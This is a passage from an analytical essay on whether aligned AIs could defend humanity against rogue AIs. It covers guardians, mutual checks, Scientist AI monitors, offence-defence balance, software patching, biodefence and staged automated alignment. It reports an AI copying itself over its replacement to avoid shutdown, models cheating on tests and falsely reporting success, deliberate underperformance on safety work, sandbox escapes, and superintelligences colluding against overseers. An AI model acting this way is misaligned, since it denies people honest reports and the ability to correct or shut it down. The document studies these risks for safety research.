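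However, some values put an AI at a disadvantage. An AI that refuses to harm bystanders has fewer options than one that doesn't care about them. This disadvantage is part of the alignment tax, which is the performance, time or money that people give up to make an AI aligned. Better engineering could remove the part of the tax that comes from the difficulty of giving an AI the right goal, but not the part that comes from the goal itself.

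Carlsmith illustrates this with "locusts", imaginary agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. People couldn't do the same, because they would want to use the galaxy. Even an AI that wanted paperclips would find the burning wasteful, so people could at least bargain with it to slow down, but locusts would have no reason to agree. He concludes that a good future may require people to restrain some competition, although the control needed might itself be oppressive.

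One commenter on the talk thinks there is about an 80 per cent chance that defenders would have the advantage in space, in which case locusts could not easily take what others already held. By that estimate, ignoring the locusts would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value.

A head start gives people time to deal with such a handicap. If people hold 99 per cent of resources and an alignment tax makes them only half as effective, their share counts as 49.5 against the AI's 1, and they can still expect 98 per cent of the influence. Slower growth is more dangerous because it compounds. If people's resources grow by 9 per cent a year and a hostile AI's by 10 per cent, the AI needs about 500 years to catch up from 1 per cent. With growth rates of 90 and 100 per cent, it needs about 90 years. That time is little help if the AI can do irreparable damage before it catches up, but if the only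 danger is being outgrown, people would have decades to act.

*Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?*, a short introduction to the question, says that a defending AI must be reliably aligned and must keep a strong strategic advantage over every unaligned AI. Whether it can keep that advantage depends partly on its alignment tax and partly on whether technology favours attack or defence.

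### Living beside a hostile superintelligence

In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025) argues that such an advantage would let humanity survive an unaligned superintelligence. He compares the unaligned AI to North Korea, which has more than 50 nuclear bombs. A country with those weapons might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but North Korea today is a pariah state that ranks 178th in income per person. Barak concludes that the danger from a hostile power depends on how strong it is compared with everyone else.

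Barak divides the world's computing power between attackers, defenders and people who want to make a profit. Police forces and armies keep order today because they have far more resources than criminals and terrorists. If intelligence multiplies the effect of both sides' resources equally, the balance will stay the same, but if it helps attackers ten times as much as defenders, defenders will need a lead ten times as large. He also expects the side with more computing power to discover dangerous technologies first, which would give it time to prepare.

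He does not promise safety, and he accepts that a single superintelligence with no rivals would be able to destroy humanity. When commenters objected that people might have no defence against some new weapon, he replied that the aligned side would need the kind of dominance the United States has over North Korea, not just the parity it has with Russia.

North Korea is a good example of how a dangerous power can be kept in check, but it has weaknesses that a rogue AI might not share. Its leaders live in a known place and would probably die in a war, and it can't copy itself onto computers in other countries. Even so, much stronger countries have failed for decades to take away its nuclear weapons. People who defended themselves by containing a rogue AI would probably have to keep containing it indefinitely.

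### One guardian

These arguments leave open what the defending AI would do. The most powerful kind is a single guardian that stops anyone from creating a dangerous rival. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposed an "AI nanny" of this sort in 2012. It would be only somewhat more intelligent than people, but would have access to surveillance systems around the world and control many robots. Its builders would prevent it from rapidly increasing its own intelligence and require it to give up power within about two centuries.

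A guardian that is only slightly superhuman could not expect to defeat a superintelligence, so it would have to find every dangerous project before any of them succeeded. It would therefore have to watch companies, governments and perhaps anyone with enough chips, and be able to overrule all of them.

In return, a guardian could solve problems that copying can't. In a passage that Toph's Notes reproduces, Bostrom discusses how a single dominant power could permanently prevent people from launching AIs that were more efficient but less desirable. That would stop Carlsmith's locusts, and also Dr. Amoral, however fast he worked. But everything would depend on one system. If the guardian turned out to be unaligned, it would already have the surveillance and the robots, and no other AI would be strong enough to stop it.

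### Many AIs that check each other

Altman and Musk instead wanted no AI to be strong enough to overpower the rest. Each system needs to be only roughly as capable as the others, but the well-behaved ones together need to be much stronger than any that go wrong. LeCun and Barak both rely on this kind of balance.

The main attraction of a balance among several AIs is that it can tolerate mistakes. Suppose there are five leading AIs, each with a 20 per cent chance of being unaligned. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five are unaligned is about 1 in 3,000. If all five companies use the same training method and share the same flaw, the chance is 20 per cent, and five systems are no safer than one. One of Barak's critics expects the failures to be shared for this reason. Another commenter replied that different companies give their AIs different values. The balance would also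 fail if the AIs cooperated against people.

Musk still favours having rivals check each other. Fortune reported in July 2026 that he wanted competing AI companies to review one another's most advanced models before release, with government as a last resort. Competitors have the expertise and motivation to find faults, but they also have a reason to delay a rival's product. Musk's interview was recorded shortly before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. A review just before release could have come too late to prevent the breach, which began in an internal test.

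### A predictor without aims of its own

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, would rather defend with an AI that doesn't act. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he describes an experiment in which an AI read in its files that a new version was about to replace it, and copied itself over that version. When the human trainer asked what had happened, the AI considered how to avoid being shut down. An AI that only answers questions, and has no stake in the answers, would have no reason to behave like this.

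Bengio and his colleagues proposed such a system in 2025 and called it Scientist AI. One part would develop theories about the world from data and estimate how likely each was to be true. Another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities rather than a single confident answer. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero the same year to develop it.

To use Scientist AI as a guard, people would place it between another AI and the outside world. Whenever the other AI proposed an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm. If the estimate was above a limit that people had set, the action would not go ahead. The guard would not need robots, weapons or the freedom to make plans. But it would need to understand an action's consequences about as well as the AI that proposed it, or a clever opponent could find a harmful plan that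 looked safe.

This design has an advantage over the guardian because a predictor doesn't act to defend its mistakes. But it can check only the AIs connected to it, and a rogue AI on stolen computers would not submit its actions for approval. More generally, Bengio argues in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that knowing how to build a safe superintelligence doesn't prevent somebody else from building a dangerous one. He thinks a single person who wanted to kill large numbers of people might build one if the instructions and hardware were easy to get.

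People could also turn the predictor into a more dangerous system that pursues goals. Bengio notes that programmers had already done this to language models with little agency, by running them inside a program called Auto-GPT. Someone who stole a very good predictor could repeatedly ask it which action was most likely to achieve a goal and have another program carry out the answers, so its owners would have to guard it as carefully as an AI that acts for itself.

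### AI workers for defence and research

The least dramatic way to defend with aligned AI is to have many AIs do the work people would do if they had the time. They could find and repair flaws in software, test new models for dangerous behaviour and research better alignment methods. In his 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith argues that AI is already speeding up the development of more capable AI, and that people should therefore make sure it speeds up safety work as well.

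These workers need less power than any other defender that takes action, since they can do much of the job without controlling anything outside a laboratory. Their work is easier to check in some fields than in others. An engineer can confirm a flaw that an AI reports in the Linux operating system, but if the AI proposes a new way to align a superintelligence, people may not find out that the method is wrong until they use it.

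Carlsmith expects the approach to work best within a range of AI ability he calls a sweet spot. AIs in this range are capable enough to speed up safety work dramatically but too weak to take power from people, given the safeguards in place. Better safeguards would raise the upper limit, so the first AIs used for safety work could make it safe to use somewhat more capable ones.

The range may be very narrow or may not exist, because an AI that understands alignment well enough to solve it may also understand how to escape. Carlsmith discusses this objection and two others. People may be unable to tell good safety research from bad, and an unaligned AI may deliberately do poor work on safety while doing everything else well. The companies may also fail to give the AIs enough time or computing power, especially if a rival is about to overtake them.

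Barak favours using AI for safety research but doubts that companies will be able to wait for its results. AI improves unevenly and many companies are deploying it at once, so he expects people to put AIs in charge of important work before any AI becomes a superhuman safety researcher. He also thinks that safety, like computer security, depends on many layers of protection rather than one brilliant idea.

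Good ideas also take time to spread. Researchers knew in 1996 that MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file, had weaknesses. They had practical attacks by 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020. An AI could find a thousand flaws in a day and make little difference if the owners of the affected machines had no system for installing the repairs quickly. Barak therefore wants companies to build such systems now, and to keep a fixed and sufficiently high share of their computing power on safety, instead of planning to switch to safety work once their AI is good enough to do it.

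## Whether defence can keep up with attack

The offence-defence balance is the amount of resources needed to attack successfully, compared with the amount needed to prevent the attack. It determines how much stronger than a rogue AI a defending AI has to be, or whether a weaker one might do. If attack and defence always took equal resources, a defending AI as capable as the rogue AI would be enough. However, the balance depends on the target. One person can burn down a barn that ten people took a month to build, but the same person would fail against a bank vault.

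### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

Suppose a country has to spend $3 million on its army to defeat a neighbour that has spent $1 million on defence. Security scholars have often described this as a balance of three to one. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that this assumes the ratio stays the same when both sides spend more. They expect the ratio to change. In many kinds of conflict, they expect extra spending on both sides to help attackers at first and defenders later.

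For example, half a wall along a border gives little protection because attackers can go round it, so the second half is worth far more than the first. In 1940 France had fortified only part of its border, and the German army took advantage of the gap.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in the search for zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the developers don't. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. If each side finds flaws at random, then on average

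flaws the attacker can use = A × (N − D) / N

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find 10 at random. On average, the defender finds and fixes one of the attacker's 10, which leaves 9 the attacker can use. If better tools let each side find 50, the attacker has 25 left. If each side finds 90, the attacker has 9 again, and if both find all 100, it has none. Two equally good AIs could therefore make a program more or less safe than it was before, depending on how good they are.

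The formula doesn't account for new flaws. Programmers keep adding them, so the defender has to find them faster than they appear. It also ignores that both sides will tend to find the same flaws if they use similar tools, which helps the defender. Finally, it treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. If the defender knows about all 100 flaws but has repaired only 20, an attacker who finds 50 can still use 40 of them.

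Higher spending by both sides benefits defenders only if they can eventually cover everything. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, a warship probably can't do this against missiles, because interceptors packed densely enough to stop every missile would get in each other's way. If the ship fires one interceptor at each missile and nine in ten succeed, an attack with ten missiles scores one hit and an attack with a hundred scores ten, even though the ship has fired ten times as many interceptors.

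Some writers think fears about the balance between attack and defence are exaggerated. Maxwell Tabarrok argued in 2023 that it rarely changes, partly because death rates from conflict show no long-run trend. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* replies that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance, because they also depend on how often people choose to fight, and people may avoid a war because neither side could defend itself. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance*, another forum essay, compares worries about a badly upset balance to predictions that civilisation would collapse as oil ran short. The comparison works if danger attracts money into defence the way high prices attract money into drilling. But people might have no time to respond to an AI that had already taken over, whereas drillers have years to respond to a high price.

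### How capable the defender has to be

*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* argues that an aligned AI can protect people indefinitely only if it has broadly all the capabilities of the unaligned AIs it defends against. It may need more or less of each capability, and some that the attackers don't need. For example, security services, like terrorists, need to be able to shoot and to work out where a city is vulnerable, but they also need to track suspects. In computing, a criminal hacker who changes sides can do useful security work, and a security engineer could write harmful software.

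The essay suggests several reasons for this. Attackers and defenders both need to understand the systems they are fighting over and look for weaknesses. A lopsided conflict can also contain evenly matched ones. An army occupying a country is much bigger than the guerrillas it faces, but when patrols from the two sides meet, both need to shoot well.

If the thesis is right, weaker AI wouldn't be enough for defence, and people would have to build an AI that could cause the catastrophe they want it to prevent.

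The essay describes itself as not well argued and its thesis as probably too strong. The main exception to the thesis is that a defender can sometimes block a whole category of attacks without knowing about any particular one. A household that boils its drinking water doesn't need to know which germs are in it. In software, a mathematical proof can rule out a whole type of flaw, and writing such a proof takes different skills from breaking into computers. The more attacks people can block this way, the less capable their defending AI needs to be.

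### What holds a defending AI back

A defender has to protect every weakness because an attacker needs only one. otto.barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, think this is why offence has often won. But an attacker's plan may need many steps, and the defender can stop it at any of them. If the defender has a 20 per cent chance of stopping each step, a one-step plan succeeds 80 per cent of the time and a ten-step plan only about 11 per cent of the time.

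Short routes to a takeover are therefore the most dangerous. If an attacker can take over by winning in one field, good defences in the others won't save anyone, which otto.barten and Martin call a "single domain theorem". The theorem is true almost by definition, but it is a useful warning against judging defences by their average strength across fields. A defending AI could be far ahead in computer security and persuasion and still lose to an attacker that uses a disease.

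A rogue AI can also do things that a defending AI can't. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes, quoted in a forum comment by Max Ra, writes that a rogue AI can steal resources, lie to people and institutions, and cause wars or blackouts, and that it doesn't have to get people with different interests to agree. A defending AI would need to spare the people it protects, so it would have to consider the hospitals before blacking out a city to trap its opponent. It may also have to wait for human approval, which was the problem with Vermeer's hunter/killer AI. Its builders will also have incurred an alignment tax that a careless rival avoided.

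The law would also restrict a defending AI, because the people who run it are liable for what it does. otto.barten and Martin consider what different organisations could do with one. A security company could protect its clients' computers but would have few legal options beyond them. A police force could act only after the rogue AI had broken a law, and only on its own territory. An army could act abroad, but another country might treat this as an act of war. If a rogue AI gained power entirely by persuading people, it might never give the police a legal reason to stop it.

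Some owners might also want their AI to take over because they think it would run the world better. They would refuse to let anyone interfere. Governments could give defending AIs wider powers, but otto.barten and Martin warn that these powers could themselves become a threat.

### What works in its favour

The defender's biggest advantage is probably its greater computing power. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula illustrates the effect. If a program has 100 flaws, each side finds 20 and the defender repairs those it finds, the attacker can use 16 of the 20 it found. If the defender has enough extra computing power to find and repair 90, the attacker can use only 2.

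A defender that works with a system's owners also has legal access to it. It can read the source code and login records, and it can install repairs without breaking in. It can do much of this before anyone attacks, so a later rogue AI can't use the flaws that the defender has already repaired.

Institutions can also help defenders. otto.barten and Martin mention money, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview helped one bank detect and block a fraudulent transfer of more than $1.5 million, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*. The model was useful because the bank already had the authority to stop the payment. A rogue AI trying to move the same money would have had to deceive the bank or break into it.

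### Buterin's reply to "AI 2027"

In April 2025 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and several colleagues published "AI 2027", a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. In one of its two endings, an unaligned AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world and kills almost everyone in 2030, mainly with engineered diseases.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the scenario gives one side enormous new powers and leaves everyone else's defences roughly where they were. He points out that the scenario also expects cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to install air filters and sensors in buildings.

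He expects computer security to favour defenders in the end. An AI with a superhuman ability to find software flaws is dangerous while only attackers have it, but once everyone has one, developers can run it on their software before release. He makes a similar argument about persuasion. Each person could have a loyal AI on their own device that warns them about scams and manipulation. A superhuman persuader would then face a person helped by an AI almost as capable. Getting one to everybody would take a long time, but politicians, civil servants and a few others who make the main decisions could have one much sooner.

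Buterin's defences depend on three conditions:

- Local authorities control physical security, and Consensus-1 doesn't control all of them.
- Consensus-1 can't hack every country's defences and disable them at once.
- It doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

He calls his arguments speculative and doesn't promise that people would win cleanly, but he thinks a high chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that was already powerful and had a lot to lose. He also prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt the wolves, because a rogue AI could take over a central system for hunting threats and use it against people.

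Kokotajlo (2025) replied in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that people may not have a loyal AI to defend them. In the ending Buterin criticises, nobody has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Another commenter added that all the best AIs in that scenario are on the same side, so people would rely on them to develop the defences. If air filters would hinder a takeover, the AIs could produce bad ones or none at all.

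Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeover, thought that people might catch AIs holding back on defensive work. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for a separate list. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had left out, this would be some evidence that the AI was holding back, and the company could train it not to. Kokotajlo doubted that employees would agree on what an omission meant. He compared them to the public, which can't agree on whether OpenAI's neglect of some governance reforms is sinister or ordinary. Lukas Finnveden replied that a company's whole staff would have far more influence over its AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be true if everyone at the company distrusted the AI, but he had been imagining a company whose leaders trusted it.

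Buterin's defences therefore depend on at least one capable AI being aligned, which is the fifth premise. They make it easier to survive one company's failure to align its AI if another company has succeeded.

Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about how far behind the aligned AI could be without losing. Kokotajlo feared that defenders who were six months behind would lose, and he expected alignment to set a company back by more than three months. Davidson thought that six months would matter little, because building physical infrastructure takes years. Kokotajlo could be right about contests that depend on software and Davidson about those that depend on physical construction, since thinking faster helps much less with building things than with writing software.

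The answer also depends on how fast AI is improving. Buterin told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratio between the leader and the rest stays the same. If growth keeps accelerating, he said, the leader pulls further ahead. For example, if two AIs double in power every year, a six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as powerful as the other. If progress speeds up until they double every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as powerful.

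Yudkowsky doubted that people would build defences in time even if they could. He asked why nobody had prepared for AI-induced psychosis by making an AI that could talk people out of it. This is only one example, and developers may not have foreseen the problem, but Buterin's argument depends on people spending heavily on protection against attacks that have not happened yet.

Kokotajlo also disagreed about the wolves, arguing that society protects people from murder by catching murderers because it would be impractical for everyone to wear body armour. But he accepted several of Buterin's points, including that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in "AI 2027" and that defenders would benefit from more time.

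### Repairing software

Computer security ought to be one of the easier fields to defend, because a properly repaired flaw stays fixed and copying the repair to a million machines takes little effort. AI is now also very good at finding flaws. Google's Big Sleep agent found its first zero-day in real software in late 2024, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*.

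In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the company was inviting about 150 more organisations to join. The Decoder reports that Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. An earlier Claude model had found less than a tenth as many in a previous version.

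Repairs have been much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had the model examine more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it reported 23,019 possible flaws. Reviewers checked 1,752 of those it rated serious and found that 90.6 per cent were real and 62.4 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated.

By Anthropic's own count, quoted in Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, the company had told 281 projects about 1,596 flaws by 22 May and knew of 97 repairs. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* reports that developers took about two weeks on average to repair a serious flaw, and that some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Developers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. The two-week average presumably leaves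 out the other 455, so the typical wait will be longer.

The gap has widened since then:

| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found in open-source software | Flaws recorded as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 97 |
| 8 September | 26,153 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 217 |

The later figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by a company that sells information about software flaws. Only 15 of the fixes came after 8 September, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings.

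These numbers make the repair effort look worse than it is. Nobody has confirmed most of the findings, and Anthropic had made only 7,349 of them public by November. Its record of fixes is also incomplete, since VulnCheck counted 442 entries credited to Anthropic in public records of software flaws. Businesses have done better with their own software. HotHardware reports that users of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that finds flaws and suggests repairs, patched 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

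There are also doubts about the quality of the findings. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in June that there was "something fishy about the data", and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). VulnCheck reports that the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as minor flaws, with nine still to assess. Those reports came from a newer Anthropic service that leaves the checking to the developers, so every false alarm takes time they could have spent on repairs.

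Attackers had used only two of VulnCheck's 442 flaws by November. VulnCheck suspects that the flaws were not very useful to them, but such low use is also what people would hope to see if defenders were finding flaws first.

Attackers are getting better tools too. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated multi-stage attacks. A simulation can't show how the model would do against a real company whose staff were fighting back, although OpenAI's agents did get into Hugging Face's systems in July. HotHardware reports that Google has confirmed the first case of real attackers using a zero-day exploit developed by AI.

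Early access gives defenders a head start, but it may be short. When Anthropic published its first Glasswing results in May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already publicly available and came close to Mythos Preview on most of the benchmarks Anthropic cited. The number of flaws to repair will probably keep growing. In November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, which the company says is better at finding flaws and less likely to break out of its test environment (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

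Much open-source software is still at the stage in Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula where better tools on both sides help attackers, because a flaw should count towards the defender's total only once it is repaired. Judging by Firefox, a developer with paid engineers can move beyond this stage. For developers without them, an AI that writes, tests and helps install reliable repairs would now do more good than one that finds another 10,000 flaws. OpenAI took a step in that direction with its work on Linux, in which AI drafted fixes as well as finding flaws.

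### Stopping a disease

Biological attacks are harder to defend against because nobody can vaccinate or treat eight billion people overnight. If infections doubled every three days with nothing to slow them down, one case would become more than eight billion in about 100 days. In January 2020 Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of scientists publishing the virus's genome, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Trials and manufacturing took most of that time. An AI that designed the same vaccine in a second would have saved only a few days, though it might also have found ways to run trials or factories more efficiently.

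In ratings they call speculative, otto.barten and Martin describe biology as strongly favouring attackers and computer security as moderately favouring them. Their proposed defences include watching for new pathogens, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and spreading vaccine production across many sites. They also mention vaccines that spread from person to person, which could keep pace with a disease, but they are unsure whether these would be legal or acceptable to the public.

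Buterin puts more weight on measures that slow any airborne disease. He estimates that cleaner air could reduce transmission fourfold, that telling people immediately when they are infected could reduce it threefold, and that strengthening the immune system could reduce it by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce it 18-fold. Measles is among the most infectious diseases known, and one case infects about 15 others in a population without immunity. These measures would lower that to about 0.8, so the outbreak would die out.

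The three factors are rough guesses, and they assume that nearly everyone has the protection. If half of all transmission happens in places without clean air, the fourfold reduction from clean air shrinks to 1.6-fold, so most of the benefit comes from covering the second half. The total reduction then falls from 18-fold to about 7-fold. Each case of measles would infect about two other people, and the disease would keep spreading.

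Detecting a new disease early is also difficult. Buterin notes that the PCR tests used during the Covid-19 pandemic can find only known genetic sequences, so spotting an unknown virus requires more complex methods. He thinks that if enough places used these methods, a disease could hardly spread around the world unnoticed.

Air filters and virus detectors are an example of the exception to the symmetry thesis. They work against diseases nobody has thought of yet, and people can install them without an AI that can design diseases. But installation takes years, so a defending AI first switched on during an outbreak would be too late to install them, even if it were as capable as the attacker.

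## Whether the defending AI would stay on the human side

Air filters and repaired software would make a defending AI's job easier, but people would still need at least one capable AI they could rely on. The fifth premise is that builders can make such an AI aligned and keep it aligned. An AI could also be secretly loyal to one of its builders. That risk depends on whether people can trust the builders, which is the subject of the sixth premise.

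### The circularity objection

One objection is that an aligned defending AI would be available only when people hardly needed it. If people could reliably align a superintelligence, they would have much less to fear, because the first one would probably be on their side. If they could not, a defending AI built with the same methods would probably be unaligned too, and people would face two dangerous systems.

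The objection is stronger in some situations than in others. Suppose two companies each build a superintelligence, with the same chance of aligning it, and one company's failure doesn't make the other's more likely. A defending AI can help only if exactly one of the two systems is aligned.

| Chance that each AI is aligned | Chance that at least one is unaligned | Chance that the other is aligned in that case |
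|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19% | 95% |
| 50% | 75% | 67% |
| 10% | 99% | 18% |

If alignment nearly always fails, the objection is right, because people who need an aligned AI will rarely have one. If alignment usually works, at least one of the two AIs is still unaligned about one time in five, but people can then nearly always turn to the other. The table doesn't cover the case where any flaw in one AI is also in the other, which would mean people never have an aligned AI when they need one.

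### Careful and careless builders

One reply to the objection is that some builders will be more careful than others, as in Scott Alexander's race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Drexler (2025), much like Bengio, argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that people would therefore need defences even after solving the technical problem.

This is a good answer to the claim that a defending AI would be unnecessary if alignment were possible, but it doesn't show that alignment is possible. Carelessness can explain why one company fails to align its AI, but a careful company still has to know how to align its own.

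Outsiders may also struggle to tell which company was careful, since an unaligned AI may behave well until it has more power. Two companies could each offer their AI as the defender against the other's.

### Aligning each system with help from the last

The other main reply is that people could align a superintelligence in stages, by aligning a modest system, using it to help align a slightly stronger one, and continuing from there.

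Carlsmith calls an important stage on this route an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), meaning an AI that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one requires no more knowledge than building an aligned superintelligence, and may require less. There are few human alignment researchers, and an alignment MVP would work much faster than they do.

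Carlsmith expects any AI capable of taking over to be capable of research at this level too. Such an AI would eventually need to do the research for itself, because it would want its successors to share its aims. So before anyone lost control, some company would probably have had an AI clever enough to help. As with other safety work, the difficulty is getting the AI to do the research honestly and in a form people can judge.

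He thinks people can judge some alignment research much better than the rest. They can easily see whether a test score has gone up, and they are fairly good at judging experiments and mathematics. But they have a poor record in fields such as philosophy, where they mostly have to think about an argument and decide whether they believe it. He would start by automating the experimental work and use it to develop better ways of checking the rest.

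*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a chain. People and many copies of Agent N study Agent N+1 and estimate the probability that it is secretly pursuing aims of its own. If the estimate is low enough, they use Agent N+1 to help assess Agent N+2. Nobody can align the first agent this way, because there is no earlier one to help.

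### How errors build up along the chain

Each approval could be wrong. If there is a 95 per cent chance that an approved system really is aligned, given that the one before it was, the chance that all the systems in a chain of ten are aligned is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

or about 60 per cent. After twenty steps it is about 36 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance over ten steps, each approval would have to be right about 99.5 per cent of the time.

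People could take fewer, larger steps, but they would probably make more mistakes at each one. If each of five steps has a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is about 59 per cent, so halving the number of steps does not help if it doubles the chance of error at each one. The nested oversight that Engels and colleagues studied involves the same trade-off.

The later steps will probably be harder too, because the systems become more difficult to understand. If the chance of a mistake rises by one percentage point per step, from 1 per cent at the first to 10 per cent at the tenth, the overall chance of success is about 57 per cent. The first five steps would all go well about 86 per cent of the time, but the last five only about 66 per cent, so a company that had succeeded five times would still face most of the risk.

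The calculation treats the steps as independent. If every step uses the same method, and that method either always works or always fails, the whole chain's chance of success stays at 95 per cent. The calculation also assumes that a chain never recovers from a mistake. That seems reasonable if the unaligned system understands its position, because it could approve a successor that shares its aims.

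Only unnoticed mistakes count here. If people can't find a way to align Agent N+1 and know it, they can stop. Bowkis and colleagues are more worried that the research will look convincing and be wrong, even if none of the AIs is trying to sabotage it. They give several reasons why people might miss an AI's mistakes more often than a human researcher's:

- Training rewards AI for work that human judges approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones the judges don't notice.
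- AI makes mistakes that a person would not think to look for. For example, it might name a test in a way that gives away its purpose to the model taking it.
- It can produce far more research than people have time to read properly.
- Its arguments may eventually use ideas that people can't follow.

Current models already give some cause for concern. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples.

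Scientists can usually correct their mistakes because later experiments expose them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible aether, and physicists gave up the idea after experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity. The mistake harmed nobody in the meantime. If people wrongly approve a superintelligence, they may not get the chance to run an experiment that would expose the mistake.

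### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere tested the first part of this plan in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). They assigned copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten known faults in other models, including deception, power-seeking, and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth).

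Five AI researchers worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model and shared the results with each other. Each attempt used about half an hour of training on one chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five tests of the fault, and the researchers never saw the test questions. The researchers couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and a method didn't count if it made the small model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

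For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on another test that the AI researchers did not know about. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Models trained with these methods also did better than the untrained model in nearly all of the open-ended conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues compared these methods with 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. The AIs took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the human ideas. Each AI cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for each person.

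The comparison favours the AI because the people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the AI could try again after each score. The AI's score for each fault is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its lead is luck. For three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, but this may mean only that people need to try things out too. The result is better evidence that AI can easily search through many possible repairs than that it has better ideas than people.

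Another experiment is closer to a step in the chain. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on an index of general ability (158 to Sonnet 5's 156). In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training examples. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and brought the model's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

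So a weaker model can do useful work on a stronger one, at least when the gap is small. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was working towards the same kind of test that produced the final score. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

The main limit is that the ten faults were already known, and each had a test whose score an AI could raise. A new or rare fault has no test. Chen and colleagues warn that some faults may appear only after days of work, which would make each experiment much longer, and they suspect that alignment could then improve more slowly than ability. The fault that matters most in a defending AI, a willingness to turn on people once it could win, might never appear in a half-hour experiment on a small model.

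### Why rival AIs might make a deal

People could try to catch a bad link in the chain by having several AIs check one another. This fails if the AIs collude against the people relying on the checks.

Yudkowsky thinks superintelligences would cooperate with one another against people. If twenty systems much smarter than people can all get more of what they want by cooperating than by betraying one another, he considers it hubris to think people could stop them from cooperating. Their aims need not be similar. One might want paperclips and another digits of pi, but both would probably rather share the world's resources than leave people free to switch them off.

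Each AI would still have to trust the others not to report a plot. People could reward an AI that did, perhaps by letting it keep running. Yudkowsky answers that superintelligences could predict one another well enough to cooperate only with those that would cooperate in return. He argues that people couldn't take part because they can't predict the AIs that well. If they could, he adds, they wouldn't need several AIs, since they could make a reliable bargain with one.

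Critics reply that two AIs with unrelated aims have no more reason to ally with each other than with people, and that one of them might side with people against the other. Countries with little in common except an enemy have often allied in wartime. The critics' argument seems right while people still have a lot to offer, but it becomes less convincing as people's share of power shrinks, because an AI could then promise another AI far more than people could.

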